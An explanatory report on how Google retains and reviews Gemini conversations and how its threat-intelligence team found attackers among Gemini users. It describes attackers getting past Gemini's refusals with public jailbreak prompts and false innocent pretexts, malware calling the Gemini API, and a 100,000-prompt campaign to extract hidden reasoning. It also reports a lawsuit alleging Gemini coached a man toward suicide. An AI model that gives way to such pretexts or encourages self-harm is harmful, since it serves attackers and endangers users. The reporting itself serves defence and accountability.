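# How Google detects misuse of Gemini and reviews users' conversations

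## What Google's terms say about reading and keeping Gemini conversations

Gemini is Google's AI assistant. It answers questions, writes text and code, makes images and carries out tasks for users. Google calls the consumer product Gemini Apps, which includes the website, the phone and Mac apps, and the versions inside the Chrome browser, Google TV and some cars. Google stores users' Gemini Apps conversations, and human reviewers read some of them. Reviewers may be Google employees or work for outside companies under contract, which Google calls service providers.

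Google gives two reasons for this reading. The first is to improve its models: reviewers grade Gemini's answers and suggest better ones for Google to use. The second is to "protect Google, our users and the public", which includes finding people who use Gemini for things its rules forbid. Google also has a specialist team, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks state-backed hackers, influence campaigns and serious cybercrime and publishes reports on the attackers it finds among Gemini's users.

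Google sets out the rules for ordinary users in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last revised on 13 October 2026, and in the Privacy Hub, a set of questions and answers on the same page, last revised on 26 October. Both documents describe what Google is allowed to do with a chat, but neither gives the number of chats that people read, so users can't estimate from them how likely a stranger is to see a given conversation.

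### The current rules

How Google handles Gemini conversations depends mostly on a setting called Keep Activity (Gemini Apps Activity until 2025). The setting was on by default for adults as of the May text of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2025). When it is on, Google saves chats to the user's account and can train its models on them. Google deletes these chats automatically after 18 months, unless the user changes the period to 3 or 36 months or turns automatic deletion off. The user can also delete a chat by hand at any time.

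"Chat" includes typed questions, files, photos and screens that the user shares, page content from the browser, and transcripts of conversations with Gemini Live, the voice mode. But Google uses the audio and video from Gemini Live to improve its services only if the user opts in.

Human reviewers read what Google calls "a subset" of chats. To improve Gemini, they judge whether its answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones. They also review chats to keep Gemini "safe and secure for everyone" and to deal with breaches of Google's terms. The notice has little detail on this protective work, but the hub's section on European data protection law has the most concrete description, with two examples: reviewing suspicious activity and interactions flagged as problematic, and updating Google's safety classifiers, the automatic filters that score a request or an answer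 for signs of forbidden use. On its help page about enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google says it combines automated systems with human review to detect misuse. It notifies users when it confirms a violation, can restrict their whole Google account for repeated violations, and allows them to appeal.

Once a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, along with related data such as the user's language, device type and location. Google's explanation is that it disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to service providers, so the chats are no longer linked to anyone who could ask for their removal. This makes some sense, because it is hard to find a user's chat without a link to their account. But disconnecting the account doesn't remove personal details from the chat itself, so a reviewer may still be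 able to read the name, employer and diagnosis that someone typed into it.

Users can keep their chats out of model improvement by turning Keep Activity off or, for a single conversation, by opening a temporary chat. Google still stores these chats with the account for 72 hours, and Gemini uses the last 24 hours as context for its replies. Google says it needs the full 72 hours for protection, but its only example is having the data available after a system failure, which is odd because a backup copy doesn't help catch a hacker. During those 72 hours, human reviewers may also read the chats for protective purposes, regardless of the user's settings. Turning Keep Activity off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail and the other Workspace apps and stops it from carrying out tasks in a remote browser.

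If a user with Keep Activity off reports a problem with an answer, Google collects the report and the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google says the law requires this review in some cases. The company can also use the material to develop its models. It keeps what the teams have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

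The notice also lists exceptions that apply whatever settings the user chooses. Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. It keeps certain records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until the user deletes the account. It also keeps "some data" for longer where it has a legitimate business or legal need, such as security, fraud and abuse prevention, or financial record-keeping. Google sets no upper limit on how long it keeps this last category of data and does not say whether it can include the text of a chat. The 72-hour and three-year periods are therefore not firm limits for someone Google suspects of abuse.

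### A worked example

Suppose someone asks Gemini about a medical test result at 10:00 on 1 December 2026.

Under the default settings, the chat would stay in the account until about 1 June 2028, but the user deletes it on 10 December 2026. If no reviewer has seen it, it will be gone once Google's systems finish erasing the data. If a reviewer read it on 5 December, the reviewed copy can survive until December 2029, a year and a half after automatic deletion would have cleared the chat from the account. Google does not say whether the three years run from the conversation or from the review. Here the difference is four days, but it could be much larger for a user who has chosen never to delete chats automatically. If a reviewer picked the chat in 2030 and the three years ran from the review, the copy could last until 2033.

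If Keep Activity is off, Gemini can use the same question as context until 10:00 on 2 December, and Google keeps it with the account until 10:00 on 4 December. It never appears in the user's history and is not used for training. A reviewer might still read it for protection during those three days, and the terms do not make clear what happens to the chat after that.

Finally, suppose Keep Activity is still off, but at 15:00 on 1 December the user reports that the answer was wrong. Google then collects the report and the chats from the previous 24 hours. On a plain reading, that includes any unrelated chats from the evening before. After a team has reviewed the material, Google can keep it until December 2029.

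### How the wording changed

The April text of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2024) promised more than Google's terms do now. It said that with saving turned off, future conversations "won't be sent for human review", and that storing chats for 72 hours "lets Google provide the service and process any feedback". It also said that Google took a random sample of chats for human review, used automated tools to help remove details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and showed reviewers nothing associated with a user account.

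The November text of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2024) kept all of this and added that the reviewers include third parties. In the March text of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2025), Google still said that it kept conversations for 72 hours to provide the service and process feedback, and that users could stop review by turning the setting off.

Google had mentioned protection in these documents before. The questions and answers published with the April 2024 notice gave "safety and security" as one use of the 72-hour copy, and the section on European law already mentioned reviewing suspicious activity. But Google had not told users that a person might read their chats for this reason after they had switched saving off. It had told them that no one would read those chats unless they attached them to feedback.

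Google changed these terms between 18 August and 2 September 2025. On 18 August, the notice still had the old explanation of the 72 hours and the promise to disconnect conversations from accounts before reviewers see them. But Google had already changed the questions and answers below it. They now said that turning the setting off stopped chats from being reviewed "to improve Google services", which leaves room for review for other reasons. The passage on review no longer mentioned the random sample or the automated removal of personal details. In the September text of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2025), Google renamed the setting Keep Activity and stated that, with the setting off, it would still use chats to "help keep Gemini safe and secure, including with help from human reviewers".

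The protective purpose has broadened since then. By its text of 5 May 2026, Google (2026) had replaced keeping Gemini safe in that sentence with protecting Google, its users and the public, a broader phrase that already appeared elsewhere in the September 2025 notice. It had also added the statement that people review chats to address violations of its terms. The date of this addition is unclear. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026), an automated log of edits to the notice that starts on 19 March 2026, has no entry for it. This suggests that Google made the addition before then, but the log leaves out many edits as immaterial, so it is weak evidence either way. By the July text of the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google had extended the warning about protective review to temporary chats by name. The October text has the same rule.

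None of this shows whether Google changed its practice in the late summer of 2025 or only its description of the practice. Either staff were already reading flagged chats from people who had turned saving off, which would make the unqualified promise of 2024 inaccurate, or those users lost a protection they had been relying on. The later wording is more candid in either case, and users can now find out that turning saving off does not stop all human review.

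### What the text leaves unclear

Read literally, the current notice means that Google keeps a chat for three years even if a reviewer read it only for protection. The notice applies the three-year rule to chats "reviewed by human reviewers", with no distinction by purpose. The order of sentences in the hub supports this reading. In September 2025, the line about three years came at the end of a passage that dealt only with improvement. By May 2026, Google had moved it to directly after the sentence about safety and violations of the terms.

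In the hub's explanation of Keep Activity, however, Google says that it saves future chats for 72 hours when the setting is off, and it mentions no longer period for chats that a reviewer has opened. The two statements are compatible if the 72 hours apply to the copy stored with the account and the three years to a separate copy made for review, which is probably what Google means. But someone who read only the explanation of the setting would believe that Google deletes everything after three days. Google could clear this up with one more sentence.

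The other big uncertainty is whether Google's own employees can see whose chat they are reading. In 2024, Google's promise to disconnect chats from users' accounts covered every reviewer. The current promise covers only service providers. It says chats are disconnected from the account "before being sent to service providers", and Google makes no comparable statement about its staff. Staff may still not see a name, but Google must keep some link to the account to be able to notify a user about a violation or restrict the account. It might keep that link in a system reviewers cannot access and attach only a code to the chat, or it might show reviewers the account. The wording fits both arrangements. Analysts investigating a hacking group would probably need to see the account, since they would have to connect one conversation with the next.

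Google has also stopped explaining how it selects chats. A random sample makes sense for checking the quality of answers, but it would be unlikely to find a handful of attackers among a very large number of users. Protective review therefore presumably starts from automatic flags, as the reference to flagged interactions suggests. The terms give no way to estimate how often those flags fall on innocent conversations.

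Protective review applies whether Keep Activity is on or off. In the hub, however, Google tells users not to enter confidential information if the setting is on, which could suggest that doing so is fine when it is off. The notice gives the same warning without that condition, and is the version to follow.

### Work accounts and the Gemini API

Organisations and schools that use Workspace, Google's office software, get different terms. In its *Generative AI in Google Workspace Privacy Hub*, updated on 6 October 2026, Google (2026) promises that their content is "not human reviewed or otherwise used for Generative AI model training" outside the organisation without permission. This is a much stronger commitment than consumers get. However, the word "otherwise" ties the review to training, so it is unclear whether the promise also rules out review for protection.

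The organisation's administrator decides whether the Gemini app saves conversations, and whether it deletes them after 3, 18 or 36 months, with 18 as the default. With history off, Google keeps new chats for up to 72 hours. It says this is to provide the service and process feedback, wording it dropped for consumers in 2025. Google may keep feedback for up to 18 months, but does not use it to train the models behind Workspace. Google also gives administrators audit logs of their users' interactions with Gemini.

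Google is far more specific about monitoring for the Gemini API, the interface through which developers' programs send requests to the models. According to its *Abuse monitoring* page, Google keeps prompts, any added context and the model's output for 55 days to detect policy violations. Automated systems scan the traffic, and a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity" may go to manual review. Only authorised Google employees can read the material, through an internal review platform, and Google does not train models on data it logs for abuse monitoring. Its responses range from an email asking about the customer's use, to temporary limits or suspension, to closing access to the API and other Google services.

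Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March, Google may use human reviewers to help improve its products by reading what developers send through the free service. Google first disconnects this data from the developer's account, API key and cloud project. For paid use, Google logs prompts and responses for a limited time, solely to detect and prevent violations and to make disclosures required by law. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the paid data terms even when they use the free service.

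*Preview*, a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes an email in which Google told customers that it would begin logging paid traffic on 13 December 2024 and that such logging was standard practice across the industry. Some business customers have negotiated tighter limits. For the models it designates as "Google Frontier Models", Google Cloud stores abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. For customers with one type of master agreement, the terms for those models give Google no right to have a person read the logs.

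## Objections to human review and three-year retention, and Google's replies

### Deleted chats that Google keeps

In February 2024 Google renamed its chatbot Bard as Gemini, and reporters who read the accompanying privacy notice focused mostly on its three-year retention rule. Gizmodo's *Google’s Gemini AI Keeps Your Conversations for Up to 3 Years* warned that Google might keep everything a user tells Gemini for that long, even after the user deletes it. TechRadar's *From chatterbox to archive* reported the same rule and added that Google saves chats by default. Both articles relied on Google's own text, so neither could report how many chats Google keeps.

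"Everything" was too strong, because the three years applied only to chats that a reviewer had read. But users couldn't tell which chats those were. Gizmodo asked Google whether people could find out if someone had read their chats, and had received no reply when it published. Google's current explanation of human review still doesn't mention a way to find out.

The central complaint and the warning against entering confidential information still apply under the 2026 terms. But Google has since dropped two promises reported in early coverage. Gizmodo quoted its promise to help remove personal details automatically, and the technology site BGR told readers that turning off the activity setting would keep future conversations away from human reviewers.

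Google replies that reviewed chats are not linked to users' accounts. It could keep a code that connects each chat to an account, but that would make the chat easier to trace to its author. The missing link doesn't explain why Google keeps reviewed chats for three years, because it could delete them all after six months without knowing whose they were. Google gives no reason for the longer period in its explanation of human review.

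Other companies keep some chats for longer than three years. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of six American developers. They found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, and that Anthropic kept chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opted out of training. In a table, they list Google as not keeping chats indefinitely, but elsewhere they write that all six companies appear to keep some indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google's open-ended exception for security and abuse prevention may explain the discrepancy.

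### What a chat reveals without the account

Personal details that people type into a chat remain there after Google disconnects the chat from their account, and such details are common. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined WildChat, a collection of a million chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share, and found personally identifying information in about half of the translation requests. This may be because people paste in whole letters and documents. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. These were not Gemini chats, but people have no obvious reason to be more guarded with Gemini.

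Software can remove some personal details from conversations. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an attempt to anonymise transcripts from the study's own experiment so that they could be shared. Addresses were easy to replace with a placeholder, but contextual details were harder to deal with, such as a participant having become an assistant professor in 2018 and started a popular online course in 2020. Very few people fit that description, so it could identify the participant even without a name.

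*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes one such identification. An AI agent combined hints about location, employer, research topic and publications in anonymised ChatGPT logs from the researchers' own group, then compared the timing of events with public career histories. It correctly named one member of the group. But there were at most 12 possible users, and a model had first picked out 30 conversations as relevant to privacy, so the case shows that re-identification is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work. A reviewer who is grading answers would have little reason to attempt it. The risk seems greater if reviewed chats leak or someone misuses them, and it lasts for as long as Google keeps them.

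Guesses about users from anonymised chats can also be wrong, and misdescribing people is a different harm from exposing them. Zaman and Garimella found that redaction removed what users said about themselves but not a model's inferences about them. The model misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

There is less evidence about what reviewers see. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contractors working on Meta's chatbot said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. Because the investigation concerned Meta, it can't establish what Google's reviewers see, but it shows that human review of chatbot conversations can expose users' identities.

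Google's terms allow its reviewers to see quite a lot. When Gemini operates an Android app, it takes screenshots, which Google says can include "any info visible in the app". If Keep Activity is on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots, and Google can also use photos shared from Google Photos to improve its services, with reviewers' help. The screenshots and photos may include other people who haven't agreed to this use.

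Besides disconnecting chats and warning users about what they enter, Google blurs location data before saving it with a user's activity. The saved area is larger than three square kilometres and has at least 1,000 users. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover places that users mention in the chat. The warning about confidential information is also of limited use, because people often want help with confidential matters, and it doesn't protect a friend whose message they paste in. King and colleagues recommend that developers filter out personal information by default. Of the companies whose policies they read, only Microsoft said it tried to remove such details from chats before training.

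### Consent by default

King and colleagues at Stanford University also made the most systematic case against collecting chats by default. They gathered 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, including the main privacy policies and the notices and help pages that a user could reach from those policies or from the chatbot. The researchers coded each document by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked the coding.

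All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Google also said that it might train on uploaded files and voice data, but it trained on data from 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. The researchers object that most people never change default settings, so leaving one alone is weak evidence that someone agrees with it. They want companies to ask users first. They also point out that business customers' data is usually excluded from training automatically, while consumers have to look for a way to opt out.

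The study is strong evidence about what the companies disclosed, but the researchers had no access to the companies' systems. Its text says that Google offered no clear way to opt out of training, but its table says that a mechanism existed. The contradiction probably arose because the text cites Google's general privacy policy, while the activity setting was described in the separate Gemini notice. If so, it supports the study's complaint that users have to piece together the rules from several documents.

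European and British law requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data. For improving its models, Google relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent, meaning it considers the processing necessary for a purpose that users' rights do not outweigh. It relies on the same basis for protective review. Users covered by these laws may have a right to object, and Google provides a form for this. King and colleagues are sceptical of claims of legitimate interest, and argue that a company is not justified in collecting data merely because its business model depends on it.

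Google does ask users' permission first for recordings from Gemini Live. It could presumably do the same for typed chats, but it would probably get much less data, since most people don't change default settings.

In July 2025, Google began to let Gemini work with Phone, Messages and WhatsApp on Android whether or not the user had activity saving turned on. This raised a related question about what users agree to when they leave a setting off. Google still had this rule in its July 2026 terms. To place calls and send messages, Gemini processes contacts and the phone's calling and messaging logs. Google doesn't say in that passage whether a messaging log includes the text of messages.

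Google replies that users can disconnect these apps in a separate menu. The change is an improvement for someone who wants to dictate a text message without saving the chat. But a person who turned the setting off to keep Gemini away from their phone would have to know about the second setting.

The lawsuit *Thele v. Google*, filed in a federal court in San Jose in November 2025, makes a stronger accusation about different products. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Accused in Suit of Using Gemini AI Tool to Snoop* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that in October 2025 Google "secretly" turned on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, its email, messaging and video-call services. Users had previously been able to choose whether to turn it on. They also alleged that this let Google collect private communications without consent, and that the control for turning Gemini off was buried in the privacy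 settings.

On 7 July 2026 the court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in such cases, explains the ruling on the blog *Inside Class Actions*. The plaintiffs had listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" accessed, but had not identified any that it did access or use. They also couldn't seek an order to prevent future harm, because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off. Wen does not say whether the court allowed them to amend the complaint.

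The ruling therefore didn't decide whether Google had switched Gemini on without permission or whether doing so would be lawful. It also shows that these claims are hard to bring, because a plaintiff has to describe what Google's system did with their data and Google holds most of the evidence. Someone who suspects a reviewer has read their Gemini chats could face a similar difficulty, since Google describes no way to check.

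### The complaint that Google does too little

The family of Jonathan Gavalas accuses Google of failing to step in. Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide after about two months of conversations with Gemini. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, he alleges that Gemini drew his son into an imagined war, that his son scouted a possible violent mission, and that Gemini then coached him towards his death. The lawsuit appeared to be the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini.

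The suit also concerns monitoring. According to Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims*, the father alleges that in the final conversations Gemini did not trigger robust self-harm detection, escalate to human review or succeed in steering his son to emergency services. The family's lawyer was more cautious, telling Fortune (2026) that it was unclear whether the most alarming chats had ever been flagged to human reviewers. The case is disputed, and Google's internal records would be better evidence than either side's public statements.

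A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google said that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that it would keep improving its safeguards. The reply addresses how the chatbot behaved, but not whether a person at Google saw the conversations or should have.

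Google's terms permit such a review but don't promise one, so a user in danger can't rely on it. Detaching chats from accounts, as privacy critics want, could also keep a reviewer from helping, because a contractor reading the chat would presumably have no way to contact the person who wrote it.

A company that detects misuse must still decide what to do about it. Fortune describes a case in Canada in which OpenAI's abuse detection found an account linked to violent activities in June 2025. OpenAI considered alerting the police, and says the user got around its ban with a second account. She killed eight people in February 2026. Reading more chats might help in a case like this, but the company would also need a rule for when to call the police, and would sometimes call them about people who were writing fiction or venting.

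### Whether people need to read the chats

Researchers at Google have built a way to study chatbot use without anyone reading the conversations. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can affect a published result. In its simplest form, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger privacy.

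Urania first turns each chat into a list of numbers, so that chats on similar subjects end up close together. It then groups them into clusters, adding random noise so that no single chat has much influence on where the clusters form. It estimates each cluster's size, again with noise, and skips those that seem too small. For a sample of chats in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per chat from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. A language model then writes a summary of the cluster from those keywords alone.

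This last step matters because the model writing the summary is never given a conversation, so it can't repeat a name from one. Other systems ask a model to read the chats and leave out private details, which works only if the model follows that instruction. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that summary systems without a formal guarantee can leak private information from individual chats.

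Google has since used Urania on real Gemini conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people made or edited images. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters, with titles such as "Refining Room and Floor Plan Layouts", and left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The researchers did not look at individual prompts or images, explaining that Google restricts access to users' images especially tightly. That is hard to reconcile with consumer terms that let human reviewers see uploads.

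The total privacy budget was at most 0.04, so this approach can't catch an individual offender. Suppose the published results would have a 1% chance of mentioning a certain kind of attack if one hacker's conversation were missing from the data. Including the conversation could raise that chance to at most 1.04%, because e^0.04 is about 1.04. Anyone reading the results would learn almost nothing about whether the hacker's conversation was included. With 100 similar conversations, the chance could grow by a factor of up to e^4, or about 55, reaching around 55%, so the results can still reveal a trend.

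Rare subjects are also the most likely to be missed. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and compared it with a similar system that had no privacy protection. Urania covered 72% of the topics the other system found at its loosest privacy setting, and 8% at its strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared, but an unusual form of abuse with few users would be a likely candidate.

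AI judges preferred the remaining summaries to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, suggest that this is because the remaining summaries were more concise and focused. But when Liu and colleagues had a model score each kind separately from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4, so even the preferred summaries were generally poor.

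Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who discusses the same illness in 200 chats gets weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. And Google still holds the original chats, so the method doesn't address the objection about retention. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes another Google system, for AI features that run on users' own devices, that goes further on both points. According to slides published by USENIX (2026), neither the analyst nor the system's operator can see the data, and the guarantee covers everything from one user.

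These methods could replace some of the reading that Google does to improve Gemini, such as finding out what people use it for, but they can't write a better answer to a particular question, as reviewers do. Liu and colleagues suggest that summaries could also help a company notice uses that break its safety policies. For example, Google might learn that requests for help with phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, had doubled. To find out who was making them, it would have to examine individual conversations and connect them to accounts. Automatic filters can examine conversations without a human reader, but they make mistakes, and having a person check a flagged chat before Google restricts an account may protect an innocent user.

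## How Google found particular attackers among Gemini users

GTIG's reports on the misuse of Gemini describe what attackers did in far more detail than how Google noticed them. GTIG explains its general method for government-backed groups, but in most cases it doesn't say what first drew attention to an account. The cases suggest four starting points: a hacking group that Google already tracks, the wording of a request, malware that sends requests to Gemini, and an unusual volume of requests. An investigation may well combine them.

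### Starting from a known group

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), gives the fullest account of the method. In the report, "advanced persistent threats" (APTs) are state-backed hacking groups, with labels such as APT42, and "information operations" are influence campaigns. GTIG tracks government-backed groups and their infrastructure through "a wide variety of technical signals". It doesn't name these signals, presumably because attackers would stop leaving them, but an obvious example would be an internet address or a domain from an earlier attack.

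GTIG compared the signals with activity on Google's services to find Gemini use by these groups. It then studied their prompts, using both human analysts and language models. This search is much narrower than searching everyone's chats for signs of hacking, because it starts with suspects.

GTIG's analysts read some conversations closely enough to note that one North Korean group, which kept asking for new versions of a piece of code, might be getting frustrated with Gemini's answers. GTIG does not say whether such reading counts as the human review described in Google's privacy notice or follows separate rules. Its analysts could evidently connect conversations with the groups behind them, although the notice leaves unclear whether Google staff can do this.

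Many of the chats would have seemed ordinary from anyone else. Chinese groups' questions resembled those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine work. One group asked for help with Impacket, a toolkit for working with network protocols that has many legitimate uses, but GTIG concluded from the context that the group's purpose was malicious. A North Korean group drafted cover letters, looked up average salaries and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. GTIG thinks this was probably part of North Korea's scheme to place IT workers at Western companies under false identities and collect their wages, though it acknowledges that any job seeker might do the same things.

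If an analyst wrongly believes that an account belongs to a North Korean group, a cover letter looks like evidence of fraud, and the innocent applicant's chats might do little to correct the mistake. GTIG doesn't estimate how often its matches are wrong. It doesn't treat everything a suspect types as an attack, though, and judged that most of the limited Gemini use by Russian government-backed groups appeared benign.

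Evidence from outside Gemini can make a match more convincing. Some of the North Korean questions were about organisations that the same group had already targeted in phishing and malware campaigns, which Google had detected and disrupted. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a stronger example. UNC6418, a group that GTIG has not attributed to any country or organisation, used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account credentials. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

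That is hard to explain as a coincidence, so the case is good evidence that GTIG had found real attackers and that the attackers' research served a real operation. But GTIG doesn't say whether it noticed the research or the phishing first. Google might have been able to warn the targets if GTIG saw the research first. If GTIG started from the phishing and then went back to the chats, it could make the link only because Google had kept those chats.

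Temp.HEX, a group based in China, is a weaker case. It used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information about particular people, including some in Pakistan. GTIG did not see it attack anyone as a direct result, but one of the group's campaigns soon included similar targets in Pakistan.

This approach works only for groups that Google can recognise and that use Gemini. GTIG suggests that Russian groups may have stayed away from Western platforms to avoid monitoring. It also detected APT43, a North Korean group, using several publicly available AI tools, but couldn't tell what the group wanted from them. Google presumably had no access to the group's conversations with those tools.

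### Starting from the wording of a request

Gemini's safeguards also respond to what a user asks, whoever the user is. In the January 2025 cases, several attackers pasted in publicly available prompts meant to bypass the safeguards, and Gemini refused to help. One group then abandoned the session. A refusal could also alert an investigator, but GTIG doesn't explain whether its analysts see refusals or how many it takes before someone reviews an account.

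A case in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) shows the weakness of judging a request by its wording. A China-linked attacker asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities in a system that had already been broken into, and Gemini refused. The attacker then gave an innocent reason for asking and received information that could help exploit the system. Sandra Joyce, the head of Google Threat Intelligence, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that the attacker kept using the same excuse "over several weeks" for phishing and other parts of its work.

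GTIG points out that the same questions would have been harmless from someone whose explanation was true. A classifier that is given only the text can't distinguish that person from an attacker who is lying. Making the classifier stricter stops more attackers but also turns away more students and security researchers.

The technology site iTnews asked Google how it monitors the use of Gemini. According to its article *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, a spokesperson replied that the company's data practices respect users' privacy and listed several automatic safeguards, such as removing suspicious links and using classifiers for prompt injection (hiding instructions for an AI in material it processes, such as an email). These safeguards mainly protect users from such attacks, so the answer does little to explain how Google identified a particular user as a Chinese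 hacker.

iTnews also objected that Google disables accounts after detecting misuse instead of blocking it in real time, which gives attackers time to get something useful. That is a fair description of this case. But Gemini did refuse the first request on the spot, so the problem was that the refusal was easy to get round.

The case spanned several weeks, but Google usually stores chats for only 72 hours when Keep Activity is off. GTIG doesn't say how Google could trace the activity over that whole period. The attacker may have left saving on or used the API, which has longer-lasting logs. Google may also have been watching as the chats came in, or have used its exception for security.

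### What TEMP.Zagros gave away

The clearest example of a stored conversation helping defenders involves TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group also known as MuddyWater. The group had relied on publicly available hacking tools and was starting to write its own. Gemini refused some of its requests, and this group too tried innocent explanations. It then gave Gemini a script and asked for help with it. The script was meant to receive and run encrypted commands, and it contained the domain of the group's control server and the encryption key.

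Defenders can use the domain to block connections to the server and look for infected computers that have contacted it. They may also be able to decrypt intercepted commands with the key. GTIG says the disclosure helped it disrupt the wider campaign and gave it a direct view of the group's developing capabilities. It doesn't say how many victims this protected.

This is a good reason to keep some conversations briefly, because the valuable information was in the text itself, but less of a reason to keep them for years, since attackers can change their servers and keys. Software can search for domains and keys, so a person may not have been needed to find the script. The domain would have been useful even if Google had unlinked the conversation from the account, although analysts might have found it harder to tell whose server it was.

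Other attackers revealed their plans by asking for practical help. APT42, an Iranian group, tried to build a tool for searching sensitive personal data with ordinary-language questions. To get help, it showed Gemini how the data was organised, so GTIG could see that the group wanted to find the owner of a phone number and track a person's travel.

### Starting from malware

Some malware sends requests to Gemini while running. In early June 2025, GTIG identified PROMPTFLUX, which used the Gemini API to request code that would help it avoid antivirus software. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite all of its code every hour. GTIG considered PROMPTFLUX experimental and found that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

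PROMPTFLUX contained an API key for Gemini. Google uses such keys to link each request to a developer project. An analyst with a copy of the malware could therefore extract the key and use it to look up the project in Google's systems, along with the account behind it and any requests still in the 55-day logs. GTIG doesn't describe these steps, but it says Google disabled the "assets" associated with the activity, which probably included the project or the key.

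Malware itself can be essential evidence of misuse, as with HONESTCUE, which GTIG observed in September 2025. HONESTCUE used the Gemini API to obtain code for downloading and running a second piece of malware. Because many legitimate programs also download and run files, a classifier would have had little evidence of misuse. GTIG says the request would probably not look malicious to someone who didn't know about the malware.

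GTIG could not connect HONESTCUE with any group it knew, so it looked at the samples. A single user had submitted many slightly different ones to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. GTIG inferred that one person or a small group was developing the program and perhaps testing whether antivirus software would catch it. Malware can thus lead Google to an attacker whose name and requests would not have stood out.

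Google can also trace attackers through the products they sell. Xanthorox's sellers advertised it as a private, custom-built AI for hacking, but GTIG found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google's Trust & Safety team then disabled all the accounts it had identified and the associated projects in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers.

Disabling a key may not stop an attacker for long. The operators of PROMPTSPY, Android malware discovered by the security company ESET, could send it new Gemini keys remotely, according to the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Other malware uses another company's service. For example, the Russian group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL, which sent requests to a Chinese model through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GTIG could study the program, but Google would not have had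 records of its requests.

### Starting from the volume of requests

A large number of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request shows. This matters most for model extraction, or distillation, in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train another model to copy its abilities. GTIG describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and GTIG concluded that whoever sent them probably wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

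GTIG says that Google's systems recognised the attack "in real time" and protected the reasoning. This is the quickest detection among these cases, but GTIG doesn't say how many prompts had gone through by then or how many accounts were involved. "In real time" could describe detection after 1,000 prompts, which would have prevented almost all of the copying, or after 90,000, when much of the damage would already have been done.

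The extraction attempts that GTIG saw came from private companies and researchers around the world, so a list of known hacking groups would have been little help in finding them. Google's defences include measures that can make the copy perform worse, presumably by changing what the suspected copier receives. If so, a legitimate customer flagged by mistake could get poorer answers and have no obvious way to find out why.

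The number of prompts a user sends may help Google detect hackers too. GTIG saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check code written to exploit them. It doesn't say whether the number of prompts was how it detected the group.

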